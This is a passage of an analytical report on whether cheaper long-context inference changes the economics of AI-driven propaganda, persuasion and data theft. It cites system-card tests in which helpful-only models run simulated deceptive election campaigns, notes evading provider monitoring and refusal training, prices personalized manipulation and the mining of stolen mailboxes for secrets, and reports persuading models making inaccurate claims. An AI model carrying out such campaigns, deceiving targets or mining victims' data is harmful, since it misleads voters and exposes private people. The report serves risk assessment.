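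Supervision also affects whether a large initial investment pays off. Musser considers a propagandist who trains a model from scratch for $4.6 million, the estimated cost of training GPT-3. Compared with hiring writers, the model would pay for itself after 10.7 million posts if it needed no supervision. If people had to review its drafts, and the alternative was to spend $600 adapting an open-weight model that got 85 percent of drafts right, training from scratch would pay off only after about 410 million posts. That is close to the Chinese government's entire annual output of 448 million comments, according to an estimate Musser cites.

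In 2023 he thought most campaigns would keep their reviewers, especially those that depended heavily on consistent, good-quality posts. He expected an exception for campaigns meant only to distract people, where the quality of each post hardly matters. But some operators had apparently already stopped checking. Networks of Twitter accounts were posting ChatGPT's standard refusal messages, which a reviewer would easily have caught.

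### Can a model run the campaign itself?

Besides reviewing drafts, somebody has to decide what to post, keep the accounts' personalities consistent, and react when a platform removes them. In April 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, which describes the model and its safety tests, reported a new test of whether a model could do all of this without help. Anthropic considered Mythos Preview too capable at hacking for general release and gave it only to selected partners for defensive security work.

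Anthropic put the model in charge of simulated social media accounts, in an environment with moderators and opponents who pushed back against the campaign. In one scenario, the user wanted a fake grassroots campaign to discourage people from voting for a particular candidate. In the other, the user wanted to inflame social and political divisions within a country, with messages tailored to different groups. To measure ability separately from willingness, Anthropic used a "helpful-only" version of the model, with less of the training that teaches it to refuse harmful requests.

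Each scenario had 70 success criteria. Mythos Preview met 59.5 percent on average in the voting scenario and 42.1 percent in the division scenario, compared with 54.4 and 33.7 percent for Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model. Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview still needed "substantial human direction for most operational steps" and could not manage networks of false identities or coordinate posting effectively by itself. Outside evaluators got similar results. The version with full safety training scored close to zero because it generally refused from the start.

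These percentages don't measure how many drafts a person would have to read. If a model wrote excellent posts but failed at managing accounts, the operator could drop the reviewer but would still need a manager. The cost of a manager is hard to include in Musser's formula, since one person might direct a handful of accounts or several thousand. Still, a campaign that needs people for most of its steps has substantial labour costs that cheaper inference cannot remove.

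By July, Anthropic had made the test harder. Setting up accounts took more work, the model could read replies to its posts, and the user could change the campaign's goal halfway through. Anthropic ran each scenario eight times at each of three difficulty levels and reported the median score out of 32 at the hardest level. Claude Opus 5 scored 23.5 in the voting scenario and 26 in the division scenario, and Anthropic judged that the model would need substantial human direction for "many" steps of a real campaign. In April, Anthropic had said "most" steps, but about a different model on an easier test.

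In September, the helpful-only version of Claude Mythos 5.1 scored 29.5 and 28.5 out of 32, which Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model puts in the range for its second tier of manipulation risk. A model reaches this tier if it can run a deceptive campaign from beginning to end with less than 10 percent human oversight, and can build relationships with people and change their beliefs over time without their noticing. If 10 percent oversight meant reading one draft in ten, the operator would be in the second row of the table above, where a tenfold cut in inference costs halves the cost of a post.

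Anthropic called the result inconclusive. Mythos 5.1 scored so close to the maximum that the test could no longer separate models near the threshold, and Claude simulated the people Mythos 5.1 was trying to influence. Simulated users can show whether the model keeps a campaign going, but not whether a real person would come to trust it. This limitation matters less for costs than for persuasion, because an operator can dismiss the staff once the model handles the routine work, whether or not the posts change anyone's mind.

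Later in September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 put that model slightly below Mythos 5.1 and above Opus 5 on the same test. Within five months, the leading models had gone from needing help with most of a simulated campaign to scoring close to the maximum on a harder version of the test. This rapid improvement is a reason to doubt that labour will always dominate the cost of propaganda.

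The high scores all come from versions that the public cannot get, and the released models refused the task. An operator would have to get around the released models' refusal training or find another model that could do the job, and Anthropic tested only its own models. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers selected cases of misuse that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The people involved used its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Only one case involved a model of the Fable or Mythos class, and it concerned copying the model's abilities, not propaganda.

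### The cost of an automated operator

An agent that runs a whole campaign needs far more inference than a model that writes one post, because it also has to read replies, keep track of its accounts and plan what to do next. Musser's figure of 40 tokens per post doesn't include these tasks.

In the earlier agent example, a 100-step run on GPT-6 Astra cost about $12 with prompt caching. If the agent published one post per step (an invented rate), inference would cost about 12 cents a post. A usable post in the original example cost 11 cents, including the human reviewer, so replacing the reviewer with this agent would save nothing at Astra's prices. GPT-6 Luna costs a hundredth as much, so the same run would cost about 0.12 cents a post, but a model that cheap might not be able to run a campaign unsupervised. Claude Sonnet 5, the weakest model in Anthropic's July results, scored 18.5 and 22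 out of 32.

In this example, about $10 of the $12 pays for the agent to reread context it has already processed. Cheaper long-context inference would therefore cut most of the automated operator's bill, but it would barely change the cost of a short post that a person checks. It would help most where the agent needs an expensive model, because there the price of inference can determine whether replacing the staff saves money.

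## Which kinds of misuse depend on long contexts?

Most of what propagandists and spammers publish is short. A comment or fake review takes a few hundred tokens in all, including the instruction and perhaps the message it answers. Rewriting someone else's article takes more. Anthropic's *Pricing* lists an average web page at about 2,500 tokens, so a model that reads one and writes a version of the same length handles about 5,000. That costs about 0.15 cents with Claude Haiku 5.5, Anthropic's cheapest current model.

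Recent operations still rely on this kind of work. In October 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described an Iranian campaign that planted articles and posted comments in bulk. Small models may be enough for much of it. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which small open-weight models on ordinary hardware cut the time and cost of writing short political posts in a persona's voice, although nobody has tested these models in a real coordinated campaign. Cheaper long contexts would barely help an operator who does this kind of bulk posting.

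Other jobs need far more text. The sizes below are rough estimates based on posts of 40 tokens, exchanges of 300 tokens and a persona that posts 20 times a day.

| Job | Text the model needs | How often it processes that text |
|---|---|---|
| Post, comment or review | Under 1,000 tokens | Once |
| Rewritten article | About 5,000 tokens | Once |
| Message tailored to one person | 80,000 tokens for 2,000 of their posts | Once per person |
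| Search of a stolen archive | Hundreds of emails at a time | Once, or once per question |
| Conversation of 200 exchanges | Up to 60,000 tokens | Again for every reply |
| Persona that lasts six months | 144,000 tokens for its own posts | Again for every post |

Which savings help depends on the last column. Prompt caching helps most with conversations and personas. KV cache compression mostly lowers the cost of writing, so it does little for a search that reads a whole archive and writes a short answer. That search gets cheaper when reading does, usually because a less expensive model becomes good enough.

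The price of reading can matter a great deal for messages tailored to each recipient. Reading 80,000 tokens of someone's posts costs 0.8 cents with Haiku 5.5 and 64 cents with Claude Fable 5.2. For a million people, that is $8,000 or $640,000. A person reading the same 60,000 words at 250 words a minute would need four hours, which costs $6 to $38 at the Russian troll farm wages that Musser collected. No troll farm would pay that for each of a million people, so the price of inference could determine whether anyone does this at all. These figures don't show whether the messages would persuade anyone.

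### The cost of a long conversation

To write its 200th reply in a conversation, a model has to process the previous 199 exchanges again. Suppose each exchange consists of a 150-token message and a 150-token reply. The model processes 150 tokens to write its first reply, 450 for the second, 750 for the third and 59,850 for the last. The total is:

*input tokens = ½ × tokens per exchange × (number of exchanges)²*

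If a model reprocesses the whole conversation for each reply, 200 exchanges of 300 tokens require it to process about 6 million tokens, although the conversation is only 60,000 tokens long. The total grows with the square of the conversation's length because a longer conversation has more replies and, on average, more history to reprocess for each one. Doubling the conversation to 400 exchanges therefore quadruples the total to about 24 million tokens.

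At an illustrative rate of $1 per million tokens, the 200-exchange conversation costs $6, or about $0.60 at a cached rate of $0.10. (Anthropic charges these rates for Claude Haiku 4.5, an older small model.) A human operator would cost very roughly $11 to $95 for 200 replies, based on Musser's wage figures of $1.41 to $9.53 an hour and a quota of 20 to 25 comments an hour. The $95 figure combines the Internet Research Agency's best pay with Cyber Front Z's much faster pace. At the agency's own pay of $2.86 to $9.53 an hour and its slower pace of 5 to 6.25 tweets an hour, 200 replies would cost about $92 to $381.

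Human review would make the saving from caching a smaller share of the total cost. If a person approved every reply at the 7.3 cents per draft used earlier, review would add $14.60, and caching would lower the total from $20.60 to $15.20, or about 26 percent. That is still much more than the 0.2 percent that free inference would save on a short post from a cheap model.

The next table replaces the illustrative rates with those that Anthropic and OpenAI's *Flagship models* listed in November 2026. It includes the charges for writing the replies and storing text in the cache, but not for any reasoning the model does before it answers. Costs are in US dollars for the whole conversation.

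| Model | Rereading at full price | Rereading from cache |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.62 | 0.08 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 12.30 | 1.04 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 24.60 | 2.09 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 49.20 | 2.99 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 49.20 | 4.18 |

With Haiku 5.5, the conversation costs less than a dollar even without caching. But Haiku's price rises fivefold for prompts above 100,000 tokens, so doubling the conversation to 400 exchanges would raise the full-price cost about ninefold instead of fourfold.

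The cached prices apply only if the target replies before the cache expires. Anthropic keeps a cache for five minutes or an hour, depending on what the customer pays to store it, and OpenAI sells storage for 30 minutes or 12 hours. If the target answers once a day, the operator pays full price on every reply, and a Fable 5.2 conversation costs $49, well within the range for a human. Someone trying to win a stranger's trust over several months would often have to pay full price.

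An operator who runs an open-weight model can keep the caches on disk indefinitely. For the 80-layer model described earlier, the cache for 60,000 tokens takes up about 20 GB, so a thousand paused conversations of that length would fill 20 TB. Fourfold compression would reduce that to 5 TB. The warning in *CASK* applies here more than in most cases, since the operator would be short of room for caches. But they could delete the caches and have a cheap hosted model reread the text, for about 62 cents per conversation at Haiku's price.

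### Thousands of personas with memories

In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (*Science*, January 2026), Schroeder, Cha and colleagues warn about large groups of personas working together. They define a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that have persistent identities and memories, pursue shared goals while varying what they write, adapt to reactions as they happen, need little human oversight and can work across several platforms.

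Their main concern is fake agreement. People judge what is normal or widely believed partly by how many others seem to believe it. Combining many opinions can lead to a good judgement, but only if people form them independently. If one operator writes a large share of the opinions, a reader who counts them learns almost nothing about what the public thinks, but may still change their mind or repeat those opinions. Schroeder, quoted in UBC's *AI swarms could hijack democracy* (2026), calls the danger "synthetic consensus". Memory makes the deception more convincing, because an account that has spent months in a community and remembers its members looks like a real member.

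Schroeder and colleagues say they distinguish documented trends from projections. The documented trends include fabricated news outlets and deepfakes in the 2024 election campaigns of Taiwan, India, Indonesia and the United States. They also include the pro-Kremlin "Pravda" network, which duplicates articles across hundreds of web domains, apparently so that AI companies will collect them as training data. A state-backed campaign published more articles after it adopted AI, and a survey experiment detected no loss of credibility. Language models have also changed people's deep-seated beliefs in laboratory settings. Apart from the laboratory work, none of these examples requires a long context. The field evidence mostly concerns articles and faked media, which need only a short context or a different kind of model.

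The claims that do require memory are forecasts. Schroeder and colleagues write that one adversary "could" run thousands of personas, that swarms "may" run millions of small experiments to see which messages work, and that agents can settle into communities and slowly change how people there talk. They call the ways these abilities could harm democracy "conditional claims that may materialize", depending on how platforms rank, moderate and earn money from posts. In the companion essay *AI bot swarms threaten to undermine democracy*, Marcus, Schroeder and Kunst say they "foresee" swarms. In the 2025 preprint of *How Malicious AI Swarms Can Threaten Democracy*, Schroeder and colleagues expected people to keep steering swarms in the near term, and noted that field experiments had found at most modest changes in attitude.

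The article's best evidence about a past operation can support either side. In 2016, 1 percent of Twitter users saw 70 percent of the Internet Research Agency's content, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues take this as an example of how expensive and slow human operators are, limits that AI could overcome. But the same figures would also be consistent with an agency that had plenty of content and couldn't get most people to see it. In that case, more personas with better memories would help only if they also reached new readers.

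The forecast has become more plausible since January in one respect. In Anthropic's simulated campaigns, models needed much less direction than they did in the spring. *AI agents created thousands of fake accounts* (2026), which summarises a New York Times investigation, reports that groups linked to Iran, China and Israel have used agents to run campaigns with limited human input. In October, Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues still found no clear evidence of fully autonomous swarms working at scale. They expect mixed operations first, in which people provide local knowledge, credibility and access to platforms, and models provide volume, translation and support for the personas. DiResta (2026) points out in *Production, Persuasion, and Power* that it is also unsettled whether any of this changes public opinion.

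The price of inference probably isn't what limits swarms of AI personas. Suppose a thousand personas each hold one conversation of 200 exchanges. At Haiku 5.5's full price, this would cost about $620, compared with $11,000 to $95,000 for human operators. With Fable 5.2, it would cost about $49,000 at full price, or $3,000 if every target replied quickly enough for caching. A government could pay any of these amounts. A small group that needs a top model and whose targets reply slowly might not be able to afford it, so a further fall in price would matter more there.

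### Searching stolen archives

Conversations and personas are things that people can already do by hand. Few criminals could afford to have somebody read every message in thousands of stolen mailboxes. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, argue that language models could make this sort of work profitable. They start from a simple account of a criminal's return:

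*value = profit per victim × number of victims − cost of finding and developing the attack*

Because the fixed cost is high, criminals usually attack as many people as possible and treat them all alike. Ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files until they pay, works this way because almost everyone wants their files back. Criminals might earn more if they knew more about each victim, but learning it takes hours of human work. Carlini and colleagues think models will let attackers study many victims closely instead of only a few.

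They tested the idea on a public archive of about half a million emails from 150 employees of Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001. First they had models look for passwords and similar items. A model found about twice as many passwords as a conventional scanner, with fewer false alarms. But searching the archive cost $60 to $100 with the cheapest suitable models, compared with $1.50 for the scanner. This search doesn't need a long context, since each item usually appears in a single email.

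Then they grouped the emails by employee and asked a model to describe the people each employee wrote to. The model correctly inferred that one employee was having an extramarital affair by combining clues from many messages, none of which revealed it alone. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the only model that could do this reliably, and running it over the whole archive would have cost several thousand dollars.

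If the bill was $3,000, it came to $20 per employee. If the price has since fallen 5- to 10-fold a year, the rate Gundlach and colleagues report for benchmark questions, the same work would now cost about $0.60 to $1.80 per employee. This is a loose extrapolation because their data exclude long contexts. If the affair was the only valuable secret in the archive, the cost of finding such a secret would have fallen from $3,000 to between $100 and $270. Carlini and colleagues conceded in 2025 that some of their attacks were too expensive to use widely, but argued that falling prices would eventually make them affordable at scale.

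There is more reason to worry about cheap inference here than with propaganda. Labour is most of the cost in Musser's estimate because a person reviews every draft, but a thief does not need to review what the model ignores. Mistakes also cost the thief less. Carlini and colleagues reason that if a tenth of attempts fail because the model invented something, the attacker loses only a tenth of the value. Inference could therefore be most of the cost of examining one more victim.

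Somebody still has to check what the model flags, and the yield can be very low. In another test, Carlini and colleagues ran a model over a million images from the web at about one cent each. It flagged 210 in the financial category, and they judged that 12 of these contained real sensitive information. The model therefore cost more than $800 for each of those 12, not counting the cost of paying people to check the flagged images. The experiments also begin after the break-in. A criminal has to steal the archive, approach the victim and collect the money, and cheaper reading does not help with any of those steps.

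### Notes instead of long contexts

An operator may not need a long context to get most of these results. A model can write brief notes as a conversation goes on, and ordinary software can search them and put only the relevant ones into the next prompt. The persona then seems to remember its past, even though the model reads perhaps a page or two at a time.

In *Beyond the Context Window*, Pollertlam and Kornsuwannawit (2026) measured what this saves and loses. They used a small model to extract facts from conversations averaging about 101,600 tokens, which left an average of 2,909 tokens of facts per user. For each question, their system retrieved the 20 most relevant facts, about 1,000 tokens, and passed them to GPT-5-mini. They compared this system with models that received the entire conversation. The table shows the percentage of questions each answered correctly.

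| Benchmark | Notes, GPT-5-mini | Full text, GPT-5-mini | Full text, GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoCoMo (long dialogues) | 57.7 | 92.9 | 81.7 |
| LongMemEval (longer histories) | 49.0 | 82.4 | 48.2 |
| PersonaMem v2 (personal details) | 62.5 | 69.8 | 60.5 |

Notes lost a lot of detail. On LongMemEval, the system with notes answered about half the questions correctly, compared with four out of five for the same model with the full text. A persona that forgot half of what its target had told it would soon arouse suspicion. But the gap was only 7 points on PersonaMem v2, which asks about stable facts such as a user's habits and preferences, and a long-running persona most needs to remember those facts correctly. Pollertlam and Kornsuwannawit tested a fairly simple design, which stored extracted facts without the original messages. A system that could look up the old messages might do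 better.

Someone who wants to avoid a provider's monitoring could run an open-weight model such as GPT-OSS-120B. On LongMemEval, however, that model did no better with the whole conversation in its context than GPT-5-mini did with notes. A larger context window does not help much if the model cannot use what is in it. Epoch AI also notes that models can become incoherent well before their context windows fill up, and that in long chats they can get stuck on earlier mistakes until users give up and start again.

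Which method is cheaper depends on the number of questions and the length of the conversation. Extracting the facts cost 4.4 cents per conversation, and answering a question from them cost about 0.13 cents. Sending the full text cost 2.9 cents the first time and much less once it was cached. With a 90 percent discount on cached text, extracting the facts became cheaper after about ten questions for a 100,000-token conversation, and after fewer questions for longer ones.

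Cached text has become cheaper since then. It costs 5 percent of the input price with GPT-6.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, and 2.5 percent with Fable 5.2. If the other costs in the comparison stayed the same, using notes would start to save money after about 20 questions at the 5 percent rate and after 50 or more at the 2.5 percent rate. For a quick conversation, sending everything may soon be cheaper as well as easier.

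In slow conversations, working from notes is cheaper than rereading the whole history. If each reply needs 2,000 tokens of notes and recent messages, the model processes 400,000 tokens over 200 replies instead of 6 million, and the cost with Fable 5.2 falls from $49 to about $4.40, plus a little for writing the notes. The savings are even greater for the six-month persona. Rereading its 144,000 tokens of old posts at full price would cost $1.15 for every new post, while reading a 2,000-token summary would cost 1.6 cents. An operator who can't afford long contexts can already get most of their benefit from notes, so cheaper long contexts would mainly save them the work of building and checking a note system.

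That trouble may still keep some people out. Musser's example of faked images suggests that propagandists may adopt a tool only once it is easy to use, and sending a model the whole history is simpler than deciding what it should remember. Cheap long contexts could therefore bring in less technically skilled operators, even though they add little to what skilled operators can already do.

Archives are harder to search using notes. Carlini and colleagues had some success working in stages. One model described 540 of a researcher's own photos one at a time, and another used the descriptions to work out details of the researcher's family, travel and health, so neither had to look at all the photos together. But whoever takes notes has to guess what will matter later, which is the same problem that makes cache eviction fail on some tasks. For example, notes might leave out an email about groceries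 that becomes revealing only when a later message suggests that its sender is married to someone other than the recipient. Epoch AI similarly argues that a text summary would lose much of what makes up work experience. When a valuable fact depends on small details that nobody knew to look for, reading everything at once can find things that notes would miss, so cheaper long contexts add a real capability.

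## Does knowing the target or talking for longer make AI more persuasive?

A propagandist could fill a long context with a target's old posts, a memory of earlier chats, or a longer conversation. Paying for this makes sense only if it changes more minds than a short, generic message. In the large experiments of 2025 and 2026, conversations were clearly more persuasive than written messages, while personal data added very little. None of these experiments tested a relationship that lasts for months.

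The largest set comes from *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025). Almost 77,000 British adults each talked with one of 19 models, which argued for one of 707 political positions. Participants rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, and the researchers compared the average rating afterwards with that of a control group. A gain of 10 points could come from most people moving a little, so it doesn't mean that 10 percent of people changed sides. The table shows how much various changes added to the effect.

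| Change | Added effect (points) |
|---|---|
| Conversation instead of a 200-word message, GPT-4.5 | 3.6 |
| Newer post-training (the training that shapes a model's behaviour), GPT-4o | 3.5 |
| Conversation instead of a 200-word message, GPT-4o | 2.9 |
| Choosing the best of at least 12 draft replies, open-weight models | 2.3 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Ten times as much computation in training | 1.6 |
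| Personalization | 0.4 |

The written messages moved people by 6 to 7 points, so conversation increased the effect by roughly half.

### What personal data adds

Hackenburg and colleagues tried three kinds of personalization. On average, personalization added 0.43 points to a persuasive effect of 8.5, an increase of about 5 percent, and no method added more than a point. In the simplest method, the model received the participant's initial rating and their explanation of it. In the other two, the researchers also trained models on nine personal details, such as age, gender and party.

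These profiles would fit into a few hundred tokens, so the experiments are stronger evidence against crude targeting than against targeting with a detailed profile, which a model could build from 80,000 tokens of someone's posts. But even knowing a person's own reasons for holding an opinion barely helped, and those reasons are probably the most useful few hundred tokens a persuader could have.

Choosing the best of several drafts increased the persuasiveness of open-weight models about five times as much as personal data did. At each turn, the model wrote at least 12 replies, and a second model, trained on about 56,000 earlier conversations, chose the one most likely to persuade. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) report in a preprint that this raised the effect of a model small enough for a laptop from about 6 points to 9, level with a 2024 version of GPT-4o. For commercial models,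 the average gain was only 0.6 points. Cheaper inference helps a persuader who uses this method, because 12 drafts cost about 12 times as much as one, but none of the drafts requires a long context.

Other findings on personalization conflict. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) reports four experiments on elections in the United States, Canada and Poland and a Massachusetts ballot measure on psychedelics. According to the evidence review in *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), personalization looked like the most effective strategy when Lin's team analysed three of the experiments afterwards, but it was ineffective in the fourth, which included a control group that received unpersonalized answers. The controlled comparison deserves more weight. Some researchers argue that tailoring messages to personality traits or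 moral values would work better than tailoring them to demographics. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites one such study, by Matz and colleagues (2024), which matched messages to people's psychological profiles.

The *Nature* experiments also show that a generic political conversation can shift voters' views of a candidate. In the American experiment, more than 2,000 people talked for about six minutes with a chatbot that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. The think tank AEI reports that the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, about four times the average effect of political advertisements tested in 2016 and 2020. The effects in Canada and Poland were larger. About a third of the overall effect remained more than a month later.

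### More claims and more errors

In the *Science* experiments, the number of factual claims a model made was the best predictor of how persuasive it was. Each additional claim was associated with a gain of about 0.3 points. Storytelling was less persuasive than facts, and two techniques that human campaigners use, moral reframing and deep canvassing, worked less well than just telling the model to be persuasive.

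Accuracy fell as persuasion rose. Overall, 81 percent of claims were accurate. But when the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use facts and evidence, it made more than 25 claims per conversation instead of fewer than 10, and the accurate share fell from 78 to 62 percent. They also estimated that combining the most persuasive settings would produce an effect of 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average setting, and raise the share of inaccurate claims from 16 to 30 percent.

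The false claims don't seem to be what persuades people. When Hackenburg and colleagues told a model to make things up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. David Rand, who worked on both the *Science* and *Nature* papers, told Science News that "it's not like lies are more compelling than truth" (*Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*). A model that has to produce a lot of claims quickly probably runs out of good ones. In the *Nature* experiments, the chatbots were less accurate when they supported right-wing positions, as Vargiu and Nai (2025) note in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*.

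A later study, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, found almost no correlation (0.05) between the share of a persuader's claims that were false and participants' sense that their partner had lied. Campaigns that don't mind making false claims could therefore skip fact-checking, which removes one reason to pay human reviewers.

It is less certain that facts cause the persuasion. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven newer models on 19,145 people, using the same instruction to rely on information. The instruction made no difference overall. It made Claude and Grok more persuasive, but it cut GPT-5's effect on the share of people supporting a policy from 20 percentage points to 11. Conversations with more sources and numbers were no more persuasive,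 but those that urged people to take some action were. What the conversations contained was not randomly assigned, so the models may have urged action because participants were already receptive. The models were more persuasive than real campaign videos, raising support for an immigration policy by 20 points compared with 13.5.

### Longer messages, longer conversations and memory

The 2026 study by Hackenburg and colleagues separates the number of turns in a conversation from the amount of text. In its four experiments, 6,923 people talked with either an AI or a human who tried to persuade them. The human persuaders included professional canvassers and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The AI beat the debaters by 4.6 points. It wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54 words.

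The researchers then made the AI write as briefly and slowly as the debaters. Conversations still lasted about 6.4 turns, but the AI now made about 12 factual claims in each instead of 37, and its effect fell by 4.2 points. It was no more persuasive than coached debaters. This suggests that the amount of text per turn matters a lot, at least in short chats. The experiment is better evidence than the correlations that information makes AI more persuasive, although slowing the AI down also made it less enjoyable to talk to.

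The AI wrote about 1,900 words, or 2,500 tokens, in an unrestricted conversation. A model can therefore out-argue a world-champion debater using a context length that was already cheap to run years ago.

The experiments can't show what 200 exchanges would do, because both the *Science* study and the 2026 study ended every conversation after ten turns at most. The best argument for long conversations is that the effects faded quickly. In the *Science* study, 36 to 42 percent of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants from the 2026 study again in September 2026, 5 to 10 months after their conversations, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had dropped from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero.

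An operator who wants people to stay persuaded might have to keep talking to them, which would presumably be easier with a persona that remembers previous conversations. *Tailored to you* describes an earlier study in which personalization made users more likely to see an AI as a friend than as a tool. Friendship could make someone easier to persuade, but that study measured attachment and wellbeing, not political opinions. Hackenburg and colleagues list the effect of repeated conversations as a question for future research, so the idea that memory is worth paying for is still a plausible guess.

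### From a paid survey to a real target

All these experiments recruited people who had agreed to take part, and usually paid them. Participants in the *Nature* experiments also knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025), which might have put them on guard. But disclosure seems to matter little. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) had the same chatbot introduce itself as a human to some participants and as an AI to others, and found no difference in its effect.

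Changing an opinion may not change what someone does, either. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues asked models to get people to sign real petitions, in two experiments with 14,779 participants. Conversations of about seven minutes raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. The models and strategies that changed opinions most did not win the most signatures. Presenting facts was the best strategy for changing opinions but won the fewest signatures, though it still raised signing by 16 points. Because the strategies differed little in how many signatures they won, the researchers think the main bottleneck is getting people to engage at all.

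Outside paid surveys, few people accept an invitation to chat with a bot. Chen and colleagues bought advertisements on Meta that invited people to do so. Even with an offer of $1, only 102 of the 8,253 people who saw the advertisement wrote anything to the bot, and 73 of those 102 wrote a second message.

American text-message campaigns have had similar results. Before Wisconsin's Supreme Court election in April 2026, a group supporting the liberal candidate used an AI assistant to text more than 1.1 million undecided voters. Just over 10,000, about 1 percent, replied, according to Wisconsin Public Radio's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026).

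A texting company gave a more optimistic figure in *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI* (Javaid, 2026). It said that 5 to 10 percent of people respond, and that 10 to 20 percent of those exchange ten or more texts. If so, 0.5 to 2 percent of recipients have a conversation as long as those in the experiments. Some conversations reportedly last for hours, and a long context might be useful there, but companies selling this service have an obvious reason to mention them. Neither campaign figure measures whether anyone changed their mind.

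People willingly talk politics with chatbots they have chosen to use. McQue (2026) reports in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* that millions of Americans now use chatbots for election information. The companies behind popular chatbots therefore have a large and willing audience, but an outside propagandist can't reach it just by buying cheap inference.

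### What a changed opinion costs

Chen and colleagues used their advertisements to estimate the cost of changing one person's opinion:

*cost = (cost of reaching one person ÷ share who engage + inference per conversation) ÷ share of conversations that change an opinion*

Researchers spent $199.74 on an advertisement that offered no payment and got 55 conversations with their chatbot, or $3.63 each. Inference added about 5 cents per conversation. In their survey experiment, the chatbot raised support for an immigration policy by about 13 points immediately and 5 points five weeks later. If 5 in 100 real conversations also led to a lasting change, each changed opinion would cost $3.68 ÷ 0.05, or about $74. If inference were free, it would cost about $73.

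Suppose that 1 percent of the people who saw this advertisement started a conversation, in line with the figures above. Showing it to one person would then have cost about 3.6 cents. The table keeps that cost and the 5 percent success rate fixed, varies the share of people who engage, and shows the cost per changed opinion in US dollars.

| Share who engage | Free inference | 0.5 cents per conversation | 5 cents | 50 cents | $5 |
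|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 726 | 726 | 727 | 736 | 826 |
| 1% | 73 | 73 | 74 | 83 | 173 |
| 10% | 7.30 | 7.40 | 8.30 | 17 | 107 |

For a short conversation costing 5 cents, engagement affects the cost per success far more than the price of inference does. If 1 percent of people engage, making inference ten times cheaper cuts the cost per success by about 1 percent, while doubling engagement halves it. A more persuasive model also reduces it more than a cheaper model does. Raising the success rate from 5 to 7.5 percent would cut it by a third.

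The 5 percent success rate is probably too high for real targets. Chen and colleagues estimate that changing one opinion costs $74 with a chatbot and $100 with YouTube advertisements. They assume that the chatbot works as well in the real world as in a survey, but that an advertisement keeps only 1 percent of its effect. The median expert they consulted expected advertisements to keep 14 percent. At that rate, changing an opinion with advertisements would cost about $7, and the chatbot would be about ten times as expensive.

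The cost of inference matters much more in the $5 column, which is a realistic price for 200 exchanges with one of the more expensive models. If 1 percent of people engage, a $5 conversation has to change about 12 opinions in 100 to be as cost-effective as a 5-cent conversation that changes 5. If the price falls to 50 cents, it has to change only 5.6. So cheaper long contexts could make long conversations worthwhile even if they are only slightly more persuasive than short ones. But if 10 percent engage, the 50-cent conversation still has to change more than 10 in 100, because finding another person to talk to costs so little.

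By a similar calculation, personalization that makes a $3.68 conversation 5 percent more effective is worth about 19 cents. Claude Haiku 5.5 can read 80,000 tokens of a target's posts for 0.8 cents, so personalizing with it would be profitable, but doing so with Claude Fable 5.2 would lose money. Even with Haiku, the operator would do better to collect a few basic facts, unless a longer profile makes the conversation more persuasive than the short profiles in the experiments did.

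This assumes the operator waits for someone to reply before reading their posts. To personalize the opening message, the model would have to read everyone's posts, including those of the 99 in 100 who never answer, and with Haiku that would cost 80 cents per conversation. Personalization would pay for itself if it raised the share of people who reply from 1 percent to about 1.2 percent. Personal data might therefore be more useful for starting conversations than for persuading people, but the persuasion experiments didn't test this, because their participants had already agreed to talk.

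## Are accounts, distribution and attention the real limits?

Chen and colleagues spent $3.68 on each chatbot conversation, all but 5 cents of it on advertising. Sceptics of the misuse claim think most propaganda has a similar budget, because reaching people is the expensive part and cheaper AI doesn't reduce that expense. They are mostly arguing about generative AI as a whole. If they are right, a fall in the price of long contexts matters even less, because it is only a small part of that change.

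The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan made this argument in a 2023 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *How to Prepare for the Deluge of Generative AI on Social Media*. They accept that AI makes disinformation much cheaper to create and may help propagandists write for cultures they don't know well. But getting disinformation into people's feeds still costs far more than creating it, and they say AI doesn't change that. In a companion post, *Is AI-generated disinformation a threat to democracy?*, they describe what bad actors gain as "a cost reduction, not new capabilities".

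Their main example is an AI-generated image of an explosion near the Pentagon, which briefly moved the stock market in 2023. The image was crude, with fence bars that blurred into each other. Anyone hoping to crash the market could have paid an artist to make a better one in ten minutes. The hoax spread because the account that posted it had a blue check, which made it look like a news organisation, and because verified accounts with hundreds of thousands of followers retweeted it.

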